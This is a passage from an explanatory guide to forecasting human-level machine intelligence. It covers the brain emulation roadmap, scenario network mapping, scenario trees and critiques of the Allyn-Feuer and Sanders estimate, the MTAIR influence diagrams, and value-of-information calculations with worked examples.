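- **Interpretation**, which the roadmap calls translation, means turning the images into a model. Software must trace each cell, find the synapses where cells connect, identify the types of cell and estimate how each one behaves.
- **Simulation** means running the model, with enough memory and processing power, and with a simulated body and surroundings for it to act in.

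The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions within molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. They give two years for each estimate. The earlier one assumes that prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later one assumes the trend for ordinary computers.

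| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's connections and firing | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 or 2087 |

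Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the faster trend and every 6.4 years on the slower one. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much power as level 4, which is four tenfold steps, or about 15 years (4 × 3.7) on the faster trend and 26 years (4 × 6.4) on the slower one. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million saves three steps, or about 11 or 19 years. Whether level 4 is enough or level 5 is needed is an unanswered question in biology, and the answer changes the estimated date about as much as a thousandfold change in the budget does.

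Brain emulation depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which its workings need not be modelled. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying its logic, without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because the currents affect the result only through the logic. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, because small eddies can change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that emulation would be severely limited or impossible if the brain is like the fluid.

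The roadmap works back from a human emulation to emulations of large mammals, then mice or rats, then an insect or snail that can learn, and then *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Still earlier steps are emulations of single parts, such as a retina, and a pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a running model with little human help.

### Where the three capabilities stand

Scanning has advanced a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten maps of the worm's nervous system and several of the fruit fly's. The map of an adult male fly's whole central nervous system covers about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons, and people have checked only a small fraction of those. The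 largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of the whole.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the review, suggests budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, or about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. The summary shows the cost heading toward $1 by around 2030, so the human budget would be enough only if that trend continues and holds for much larger cells.

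Interpretation is much less advanced. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each affects the next, because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine this. Researchers could fill in the missing values by recording the neurons of a living animal and then scanning the same brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes. In mice, the best recordings reach about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and are too slow to catch every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible. They propose learning the rule by which structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then applying it to larger brains. Nobody knows yet whether such a rule can be found, so this is the step to mark as uncertain on the chain.

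Simulation has come closest to human scale, but largely by avoiding the other two problems. One team simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team had no wiring diagram of a human brain, so it estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show individual neurons. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's faster trend, $1 million would have bought enough computing power for this kind of model by 2019, which was clearly too optimistic.

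The fly offers better evidence that the approach can work. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from a fly's wiring diagram. They adjusted only one number, which set the strength of every synapse. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mainly about feeding and grooming, although it left out most of the brain's chemical signalling. This gives some support to scale separation, at least for those two behaviours. Learning and memory could still depend on the details that Shiu's team left out.

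Lifelike behaviour is much weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, even though a worm has no legs. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) makes a similar point about online demonstrations in which a fly's wiring diagram appears to play video games. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator admitted that it had been trained too heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. This is a much stricter test, and the worm-fly model could not pass it.

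A newer review supports the view that measurement is the main obstacle. *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* (University of Warwick, 2026), which summarises the review, describes a map of every synapse in a human brain as far beyond what is technically or economically feasible today. The review's goal is a "digital twin" that researchers keep updating with measurements from one living person, which is more than HLMI requires. Scanning a single frozen brain once would be enough if the copy could learn.

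Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the likeliest obstacles. They were right about the money, but according to the 2025 review, the main barrier is now a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware. Their roadmap did better when it considered who would pay for each capability anyway. They noticed that the computer industry would improve processors whether or not anyone emulated a brain. Hardly anyone else needed automated ways to measure how neurons function from images, so Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this area would need the most support and be the hardest to forecast. A mapmaker could usefully ask who would pay for each step on a chain anyway.

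The order also affects how much warning people would get. According to the roadmap, if computing power came last, society would see emulated mice and then larger animals over many years as computers improved. If interpretation came last, fast computers and good microscopes would already exist, and researchers might go from emulating simple animals to emulating people quite suddenly. On present evidence, interpretation is likely to come late. The cost of scanning a human brain could still slow things down, but a government or company with $100 billion could decide to pay it.

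### Working from both ends

A backward chain follows one route at a time, although different routes often share steps. Scenario network mapping joins many small pieces into one network. Dennis List developed the method in a 2005 thesis and described it in a 2007 article, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted it for AI in 2019.

The basic unit is an event tree. Participants write one development on a large sticky note and put it in the middle of a sheet of paper. They write what would have to come first on smaller notes to the left, and what might follow on smaller notes to the right. A sheet might have "systems that learn on the job" in the middle, "memory that can be revised" on the left and "AI staff who need no retraining" on the right. If another sheet has "memory that can be revised" in the middle, the group can join the two sheets with a ribbon.

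Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend 15 to 20 experts, since fewer than ten give too little variety and larger groups become chaotic. The experts meet for four half-day sessions.

| Session | Hours | What the experts do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The present | 3 | List the technologies behind current AI, vote on their recent milestones, and make and link event trees for the most important ones |
| 2. The future | 5 | Name different visions of how AGI could arrive, then split in two. One group works forward from session 1 and the other works backward from the visions. Small groups make event trees for the technologies that either group names |
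| 3. Connection | 5 | Link the trees, vote on which parts matter, merge or remove the rest, and make new trees to fill the gaps |
| 4. Milestones | 3 | Vote on the new links, settle the map, and add a layer of milestones to the technologies |

List's original version was for organisations, which could spread the sessions over up to four weeks. Participants began with their own history, including things they were proud of and sorry about, and ended by looking for the visions and worldviews behind the scenarios. In the AI version, participants write technologies on the notes instead of events, and use the last session for milestones. The sessions total 16 hours and can fit into two long days.

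The split in session 2 is especially clever because it shows where the paths have gaps. The forward group knows what researchers can build next but may have little idea where it leads, while the backward group knows what its vision requires but may call for things that nobody can build. Once both sets of trees are on the wall, the gaps are the places where they don't meet. In the chain above, the forward group might get as far as better notes and databases while the backward group asks for a method that learns for months, which would leave a gap at step 3.

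Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that scenario network mapping can handle 30 to 50 scenarios, against two to eight for traditional methods. It can handle more because each scenario is only a component of a path, and several paths can share a component. In a traditional exercise, every scenario is a complete story about the future, so two stories that begin alike must each tell the beginning. Suppose a map has four stages with three possible developments at each, and any development can lead to any at the next stage. Its 12 components and 27 links contain 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 complete paths, too many to write out as separate stories. The two ranges therefore count different things, and forty components contain much less detail than eight complete stories. Nobody would have checked most of the 81 paths to see whether they made sense from start to finish.

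The method also lets people add more detail to some parts of the map than to others. List applied the holonic principle, which treats each component as a whole, as part of something larger and as a system with smaller parts of its own. A group that disagrees about "systems that learn on the job" can break that one note into a small network without changing the rest of the map.

There is very little evidence that any of this produces a good map of the paths to HLMI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice used their one development workshop to design the process, not to test it. A large majority of the participants found it illuminating and very valuable, which is encouraging, but people can value a workshop and still produce an inaccurate map. They recommended more development workshops and said that a full manual would need further research. Gruetzemacher and Paradice also cite excellent results from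 a related version for corporate sustainability planning, but participants there have far more control over whether the future they are planning for comes about.

The experts vote repeatedly and remove whatever is unpopular. Gruetzemacher and Paradice encourage them to suggest freely because voting will remove anything irrelevant, but it could also remove the right answer. If one person at the 2009 workshop in Knoxville had proposed starting with language and adding perception later, a vote might well have removed the idea. The facilitator can keep the rejected notes on a separate sheet, with the number of votes each received, so that someone can check them again in a year.

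The other risk is that small groups asked to fill the gaps will fill them with guesses. People given an afternoon to connect two event trees will nearly always write something, and on the wall, a note describing a guess looks the same as one describing a working technology. Notes for steps that nobody knows how to take should be a different colour, both on the wall and in the final map.

### When to trust a backward chain

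Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can overlook a gap in the path to the goal. For example, they might extend the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems complete to predict the year in which systems will complete tasks lasting six months. Working backward from the six-month task makes them ask what a system would have to remember from the first month to do the work of the sixth, which the trend doesn't show.

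But developers sometimes bypass a gap instead of filling it, as they did when models with almost no lasting memory proved research-level theorems. A gap found by working backward is a good reason to look for ways to bypass it as well as fill it, but it is weak evidence that progress will stop there.

The procedure also makes it easy to assume that the goal can be reached, because a group told to work back from HLMI to the present will produce some chain. To guard against this, Sandberg and Bostrom adopted Nick Szabo's rule that designers of an untested technology should list every unchecked assumption, along with experiments that could check it. They named scale separation as the assumption that could make the whole project fail, and proposed testing it by running models of the same small system at different levels of detail. The equivalent test for the HLMI chain would be to run the best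 candidates for step 3 in models of increasing size. If every candidate failed as the models grew, the group should lower its probability for the whole route.

A chain also depends on the definition of HLMI used as its goal, so it is worth working backward from two or three definitions and comparing the results. Steps that appear in every chain deserve the most attention because they matter under each definition.

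Routes that nobody has imagined are harder to deal with, because a backward group can only start from visions that one of its members can describe. The forward group helps a little, because it can follow a technology without knowing where it will end up. People may also give too much weight to the routes they can describe well. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation, which had a well-defined goal, with AI, which had no clear measure of how far it was from success. Since then, work on emulation, which had a detailed roadmap, has led to a map of a fly's nervous system, while AI developers, who had no comparable roadmap, have built systems that prove new theorems. A forecaster in 2008 who judged the two routes by the quality of their roadmaps would have picked the slower one. The comparison is not an even one, however, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500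 people in the world work directly on emulation.

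## Building a scenario tree and computing with it

Working backward from HLMI identifies the steps a route needs, and a scenario tree adds their probabilities. The tree is a diagram of successive branchings. Each branch's probability assumes that the earlier branches on its path have happened. Anna's plan for a café was a small tree that forked at the bank's decision. Trees for HLMI use the same arithmetic but have more steps, so a mistake in how the steps fit together can distort the result far more than a poor guess about any one of them.

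### Multiplying along a path and adding paths

Suppose a forecaster builds a tree with four endings to estimate the probability of HLMI by 2045. She gives current methods a 50% chance of producing it by then. If they fall short, she sees a 40% chance that researchers find a new method that could work. If they find one, she gives developers a 60% chance of scaling it up by 2045.

| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
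|---|---|---|
| Current methods reach HLMI | 0.5 | 50% |
| A new method reaches HLMI | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 12% |
| Researchers find a new method, but developers scale it up too late | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 8% |
| Researchers find no new method | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |

The probabilities multiply along a path because each applies only to the futures still on that path. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, current methods succeed in 500. Researchers find a new method in 200 of the other 500, and developers scale it up in time in 120 of those 200. The probabilities of different endings add because each future has only one ending. HLMI arrives in 500 + 120 = 620 futures, or 62%.

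The 40% has to be the chance of finding a new method given that current methods have fallen short, which may differ from the chance of finding one in general. If current methods fail, the problem is probably more difficult than it looked, which would lower the chance. But laboratories would also search much harder for alternatives, and that would raise it.

The forecaster can use the finished tree to update on news. If current methods clearly stall, her probability of HLMI by 2045 drops from 62% to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). If researchers then find a new method, it rises to 60%. Current methods were enough in 500 of the 620 futures with HLMI, so if HLMI arrives by 2045, she thinks there is an 81% chance that it came from current methods.

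Suppose a colleague copies her three numbers into a list of requirements: current methods must be good enough, researchers must find a new method, and developers must scale it up. He multiplies them and gets 12%, which is 50 percentage points below her forecast, because he requires a new method even in futures that don't need one. (His answer matches the 12% in her table only because she gives current methods a 50% chance of being good enough.) The mistake would be much easier to miss if the requirements were labelled "progress in existing methods", "conceptual breakthroughs" and "large-scale investment".

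### Ten conditions for 2043

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. The last column of the table below shows the running product.

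| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
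| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The condition about learning concerns time, since developers would have only about four years to train an AGI for nearly every job if it arrived in 2038. Sanders pointed to self-driving cars, whose developers could not rely on simulation alone and had to send out fleets with human supervisors. The cost condition depends on how much computation an AGI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, then allowed for early AGIs that need far less or far more. The last three conditions can hold without peace, health and prosperity until 2043, as long as no war or other disaster delays transformative AGI past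 the deadline.

This target is much harder to reach than impressive AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought some kind of AGI was much more likely by 2043, and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. HLMI has no cost condition. Without the conditions on running costs and on chips and power, the probabilities of the other eight conditions multiply to 5.4%.

### Is the multiplication fair?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raised the worry that multiplying ten probabilities together will nearly always give a low number. Even if the ten probabilities had a geometric mean of 79%, their product would be only about 10%.

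Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability. This goes wrong if the forecaster hasn't really imagined the earlier stages succeeding, is reluctant to write numbers like 98%, or overlooks ways to reach the end without one of the stages. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave each about a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely, and Trump won it the next year.

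One wrong forecast doesn't discredit a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. In a forum discussion of the paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky had named the fallacy from only two examples, and that nobody had shown that people forecast worse with stages than without them. So a better question is which of these mistakes, if any, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made.

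Several readers objected that the conditions are correlated. Better AI would lower costs, attract investment and speed up the building of chip factories, so the conditions would tend to be met together. Sanders pointed out that multiplying probabilities is exact even for correlated events, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The 46% for chips and power already assumed a world on the way to transformative AGI, and the unconditional estimate was much lower.

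But some of the numbers don't seem fully conditional. One commenter noted that if chip production had already grown massively, a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips were made, would probably matter less. Sanders agreed that their figure for war might depend too much on where the factories are now. Another commenter questioned the pair's estimate of about 0.5% a year for the risk of a severe depression, which they applied even to years when AI would already be doing a large share of the world's work.

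Substitution, where strength in one condition makes up for weakness in another, is a more serious problem, and conditional probabilities do not solve it. For example, better algorithms can make up for scarce chips. A critic in the discussion compared the calculation to adding up five random quantities and asking how likely the total is to be above average. That chance is 50%, but the chance that all five are above average is 1/2<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. That doesn't answer the objection, because even perfect conditional probabilities give the chance that all five are high, and the total can be high when some of them are low. The critic did concede that the cost condition allows for some substitution, since Sanders and Allyn-Feuer had averaged over a wide range of computing needs.

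The list also has five events that could derail progress but none that could rescue it. Another commenter added three: an international race, an expensive superhuman AGI that makes key breakthroughs, and a burst of economic growth that pays for faster development. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track, the chance of at least one doing so is 14% (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>), and the total forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the forecast would be about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that including such surprises is "very reasonable" and gives much higher numbers.

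The commenter's 5% figures were only illustrative, and a world that is decades behind would struggle to catch up. But if three small additions can multiply a forecast by 35, the forecast depends mainly on which surprises its makers included. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their framework by saying that its steps were generic and did not depend on particular algorithms. That helps with routes that need different algorithms, but not with routes that skip a condition. On balance the objections succeed, and 0.4% is too low even for someone who finds all ten estimates reasonable.

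### What events since 2023 have changed

Progress by late 2026 is most relevant to the first three conditions. AI systems that prove new theorems and rewrite large programs make it more likely that researchers will find the necessary algorithms by 2043, though these systems still lack continual learning. The evidence on fast learning is mixed. Reinforcement learning has worked very well on tasks whose answers a program can check, but Sanders worried about tasks that need slow practice in the real world, such as teaching children to swim.

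The 16% for running costs now looks too low. According to the discussion, the pair required hardware and software together to become about 100,000 times more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement would take a little over eight years, arriving around 2031 if the trend began when the paper appeared. However, the trend describes tasks that AI systems can already do, and nobody knows how much computation the remaining tasks will need at first.

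Fast growth in investment is a good sign for the condition on chips and power, although factories and power stations take years to build. Progress in theorem proving is very weak evidence about robots. Three and a half years without a derailing war, pandemic or depression also make little difference. If those three risks are spread evenly over 20 years, removing the years already survived raises the overall probability only from 0.40% to 0.44%.

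If a reader treats the first three conditions as certain, the probabilities of the other seven still multiply to only 10.4%. Progress in algorithms, learning or running costs cannot raise the forecast above that unless the other seven estimates also change. But a world that met the first three conditions in 2031 would have 12 years to build robots and chip factories, and enormous profits to fund them, so the reader should estimate the later conditions again for that world.

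### Starting from a base rate

Another entry to the same contest put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 14%. It began with a base rate of 24.8%, a weighted average of four earlier forecasts that ranged from 8.2% to 58.3% after being adjusted to 2043. The entrant then listed 28 scenarios, such as robots that can cut hair, continued outsourcing to countries with cheaper labour, and taxes on profits from AI. Each scenario had a probability, a weight for its importance, and a sign showing whether it made AGI more or less likely. Combining the scenarios gave a median of 10.2%, and the final forecast was a weighted average of this figure and the base rate (0.75 × 10.2% + 0.25 × 24.8% = 13.9%).

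Part of the gap between 14% and 0.4% comes from the definitions, because the entrant also counted AI that raised world economic growth to a lasting 6% a year or cut employment in a large sector by at least 40%. The rest comes largely from the method. Multiplying probabilities starts at 100% and can only lower the estimate, while adjusting a base rate starts from a figure that somebody has already found plausible and can move it either way.

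The weights are hard to interpret, though. Continued outsourcing has a probability of 88% and a weight of 0.7, but neither number gives the probability of AGI if outsourcing continues or if it stops. A forecaster needs both conditional probabilities, and their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the original forecast. Suppose the forecast is 25%, and AGI has a 23% chance if outsourcing continues. The chance if it stops must then be about 40%, because 0.88 × 23% + 0.12 × 40% ≈ 25%. Outsourcing is a reason to lower the 25% only if the people who produced that figure overlooked it. Since most people expect outsourcing to continue, the earlier forecasts probably allowed for it, at least roughly, and the entrant may have counted it twice.

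### Influence diagrams

Large trees are hard to draw. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 endings, and the same question may have to appear on hundreds of branches. An influence diagram shows each uncertain quantity once, as a node, with arrows to the quantities that depend on it. Each node has a rule for calculating its value or a table of conditional probabilities. A yes-or-no node with two yes-or-no inputs needs four probabilities, one for each combination of inputs. The diagram can also include decisions, so that users can compare their effects.

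The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built a diagram like this in 2021 and 2022. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI, including how HLMI might arrive. An arrow in MTAIR's diagram means that information about one node changes the probability of the next, whereas an arrow in Cremer and Whittlestone's graph meant that progress on one milestone helps with another. For example, learning that the human brain is mostly a scaled-up version of other primates' brains would make it more likely that HLMI is easier to build, even though brain anatomy doesn't cause progress in AI.

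The part about routes comes from Daniel Eth's *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021). Eth had earlier written the analysis of nanoscale probes and brain emulation. His definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, so it doesn't require robots.

The first part of the model estimates how much computation a single project could buy each year, by dividing its budget by the price of computation. For example, if a project has $10 billion and a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> operations, it can buy 10<sup>28</sup> operations. The price falls at one uncertain rate until progress with conventional chips runs out, then at another, and may eventually level off. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project of 2021 and grows with the world economy once the recent rapid growth in spending ends. A race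 between companies would raise the budget, and a large government project could raise it to about 1% of the richest country's output.

The second part contains seven routes:

- current deep learning with ordinary improvements
- evolutionary algorithms
- hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods
- designs based on cognitive science
- brain emulation or simulation
- neuromorphic designs
- other methods

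In general, a route succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, so its date is the later of the two. HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds, so its date is the earliest of the seven routes' dates. In the model, HLMI therefore requires every step within a route but only one of the routes, a distinction the colleague lost when he turned the invented tree into a checklist.

Eth estimated the hardware each route needs using several reference points, most of them from an earlier report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 18, increased to allow for what evolution has built into a newborn. Another is the computation equivalent to the whole evolution of nervous systems. The two are many orders of magnitude apart, so the weight given to each has a large effect on the estimated date.

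Eth also proposed a way to estimate the probability of the "other" branch. Researchers had come up with about six plausible methods in the 65 years since AI began as a field in 1956, which suggests a 9% chance of a new one each year (6 / 65). He acknowledged that this was naive, and it doesn't cover how likely a new method is to work, but it is better than assigning the branch a probability of zero.

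### Passing uncertainty through the diagram

Nobody knows exactly when the hardware or software will be ready, so each input is a probability distribution. The modelling software runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Here are four invented runs for two routes. Route B needs more computing power than route A, so its hardware is always ready nine years later.

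| Run | A: hardware, software | A succeeds | B: hardware, software | B succeeds | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031, 2038 | 2038 | 2040, 2036 | 2040 | 2038, by A |
| 2 | 2035, 2033 | 2035 | 2044, 2060 | 2060 | 2035, by A |
| 3 | 2033, never | Never | 2042, 2052 | 2052 | 2052, by B |
| 4 | 2031, 2045 | 2045 | 2040, 2041 | 2041 | 2041, by B |

HLMI arrives by 2040 in two of the four runs, so the estimated probability would be 50%, though a real estimate would need far more runs. The same runs show how often each route reaches HLMI first. They also account for correlation between the routes automatically, because slow progress in chips delays both in the same run.

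Eth noted two biases in this method. When the estimated dates for several routes have independent errors, the route that appears earliest is likely to be one whose date is too early. A route also has to wait for its last requirement, and the requirement that appears latest is likely to be one whose date is too late. Eth did not know which bias was larger and corrected neither.

The model also includes estimates that don't depend on the routes. One compares HLMI with other ambitious scientific projects, such as nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. In Eth's illustrative figures, these had two successes in 88 years of effort, or about 2.3% a year. The chance for HLMI should be lower, because 66 years of effort had not produced it by 2022. His formula for the chance in a given year is 1 / (Y + m), where Y is the number of unsuccessful years and m is a constant, here 44, set to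 match the original success rate. For 2022 this gives 1 / (66 + 44), or 0.9%. This estimate is a useful check on a detailed model, but it doesn't account for what AI systems can do.

### How far MTAIR got

The team built the model in Analytica, a program that lets users open each part of a diagram, read explanations and replace the numbers with their own. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, the demonstration version used an existing model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as its detailed account of the risk.

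The diagram had no loops, so it could not fully represent AI speeding up AI research. Eth included a one-way adjustment for faster progress before HLMI but left out effects such as AI making the economy richer, which would fund more AI. This is a serious gap now that automated research is one of the main routes to HLMI. A model can represent such a loop with separate nodes for each year, so that AI in 2030 affects research in 2031, but it then needs many more numbers.

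The team made much less progress on getting those numbers from experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the team first needed to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. They used pile sorting for this, in which an expert groups cards bearing terms from the field and explains the groups aloud. The team had tested it among themselves but not yet with outside experts, and had not worked out how to summarise the results. They also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the chance that the model's structure was wrong or that long-range forecasting doesn't work. They thought the diagram itself might be more valuable than any numbers it produced.

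That seems right for MTAIR. A reader who thinks deep learning will be enough and one who thinks brain emulation will be needed can use the model to find the nodes on which they disagree, even if nobody fills in the probabilities. But without expert estimates, we can't use the model to judge which of them is more likely to be right.

The work was also slow. In his thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) built a system that uses AI to extract probabilistic models from written arguments. In the preface, he credits the MTAIR team with showing that formal models of such arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual". Automation could make diagrams much less work to draw and compare, but a model extracted from an argument will also lack any routes missing from the argument.

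### Checking a tree

Readers can start checking a published tree by adding up its probabilities. The branches at each fork should total 100%, and so should the endings, as they do in the invented tree (50 + 12 + 8 + 30). A total above 100% usually means that two branches overlap, and a lower total means that something is missing.

A fork between named routes also needs an "other" branch. Missing branches are harder to see in a list of requirements, so it helps to estimate, for each requirement, how likely the goal would still be if that requirement failed. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require that AGI learn faster than humans. Their estimates imply a 36% chance that researchers invent the algorithms but don't meet this condition (0.6 × 0.6). If transformative AGI still had a 5% chance of arriving by 2043 in that case, this branch would add 1.8 percentage points, more than four times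 their whole forecast.

Adding routes to a scenario tree can make a forecast too high if they are wrongly treated as independent. Suppose seven routes each have a 20% chance of reaching HLMI by 2045. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79% (1 − 0.8<sup>7</sup>). If they all depend on the same unsolved problem and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%. Someone who keeps thinking of new routes and treats them as independent will eventually become nearly certain of HLMI. Continually adding requirements has the opposite effect and eventually nearly rules it out.

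It also helps to know how the experts were asked for their conditional probabilities. For a branch on which AI already does every desk job by 2040, the interviewer should describe that world first and then ask how likely cheap, capable robots are by 2043. Without that description, the question asks for the overall probability instead. The two kinds of answer can be checked against each other. Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance that AI will do every desk job by 2040, and puts the chance of such robots by 2043 at 70% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance must then be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If the same expert says 65% when asked directly, they should reconsider at least one of their answers.

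Finally, the forecaster can change one input at a time to see which affects the result most. In the invented tree, raising the chance that current methods are enough by 10 percentage points raises the forecast by 7.6 points, while the same increase in the chance of finding a new method raises it by only 3. But equal changes can mislead if experts are much less sure about one input than another. Suppose their estimates run from 45% to 55% for current methods, but from 10% to 90% for finding a new method. The first range moves the forecast by 7.6 points and the second moves it by 24, from 53% to 77%, so the forecaster should spend her time on the chance of finding a new method.

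## Choosing which branches to watch

A forecaster can't follow every branch of a detailed map, and she would learn little from most of them. Some events are almost certain to happen, and others are too unlikely to be worth waiting for. She needs to find the few near-term questions whose answers would probably change her forecast of HLMI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year will soon have a clear answer but may have little bearing on an event decades away, while a question about the event itself can't be checked in time to use the answer. They suggest looking for clusters of early signs that are strongly related to the distant event but only weakly related to one another. Karger and Tetlock then helped the Forecasting Research Institute develop a way to find such signs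 by interviewing experts.

### What an answer is worth

Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her forecast of another. It depends on how far each possible answer would move the forecast and on how likely each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who sees a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people. If the attack happened, her forecast of the catastrophe would still be 3%, so the cyberattack question has zero VOI for that forecast, even though the attack itself would be serious.

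McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, give a formula. Let U be the distant outcome and c the indicator, and let P(U|c) be the probability of U given that c happens. Then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much a new probability p differs from an old probability q. For a yes-or-no outcome,

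KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 17% chance of arriving by 2032. Her indicator is whether, by the end of 2028, developers have a large model that can learn from its work for months without losing old skills. She gives this a 20% chance. Her forecast for HLMI would rise to 41% if developers had such a model by then and fall to 11% if they didn't. These numbers are coherent, because 0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 11% = 17%.

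With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the calculation has three steps:

1. If the indicator happens, the divergence is 0.41 × log(0.41 / 0.17) + 0.59 × log(0.59 / 0.83) = 0.2302.
2. If it doesn't happen, the divergence is 0.11 × log(0.11 / 0.17) + 0.89 × log(0.89 / 0.83) = 0.02054.
3. The VOI is 0.2 × 0.2302 + 0.8 × 0.02054 = 0.0625 bits.

That number means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest value that any question could have for this forecaster. The most informative question possible would reveal whether HLMI arrives by 2032, and its value equals the entropy of her forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty:

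−0.17 × log(0.17) − 0.83 × log(0.83) = 0.6577 bits

The indicator's percentage of maximum is therefore 0.0625 / 0.6577 = 9.5%. On average, she expects the answer to remove 9.5% of her uncertainty.

A second indicator is rarer but more dramatic: by the end of 2028, a large company replaces its entire office staff with AI.

| Indicator | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | VOI (bits) | Percentage of maximum |
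|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that learns from its work | 20% | 41% | 11% | 0.0625 | 9.5% |
| A company with no human office staff | 2% | 66% | 16% | 0.0176 | 2.7% |

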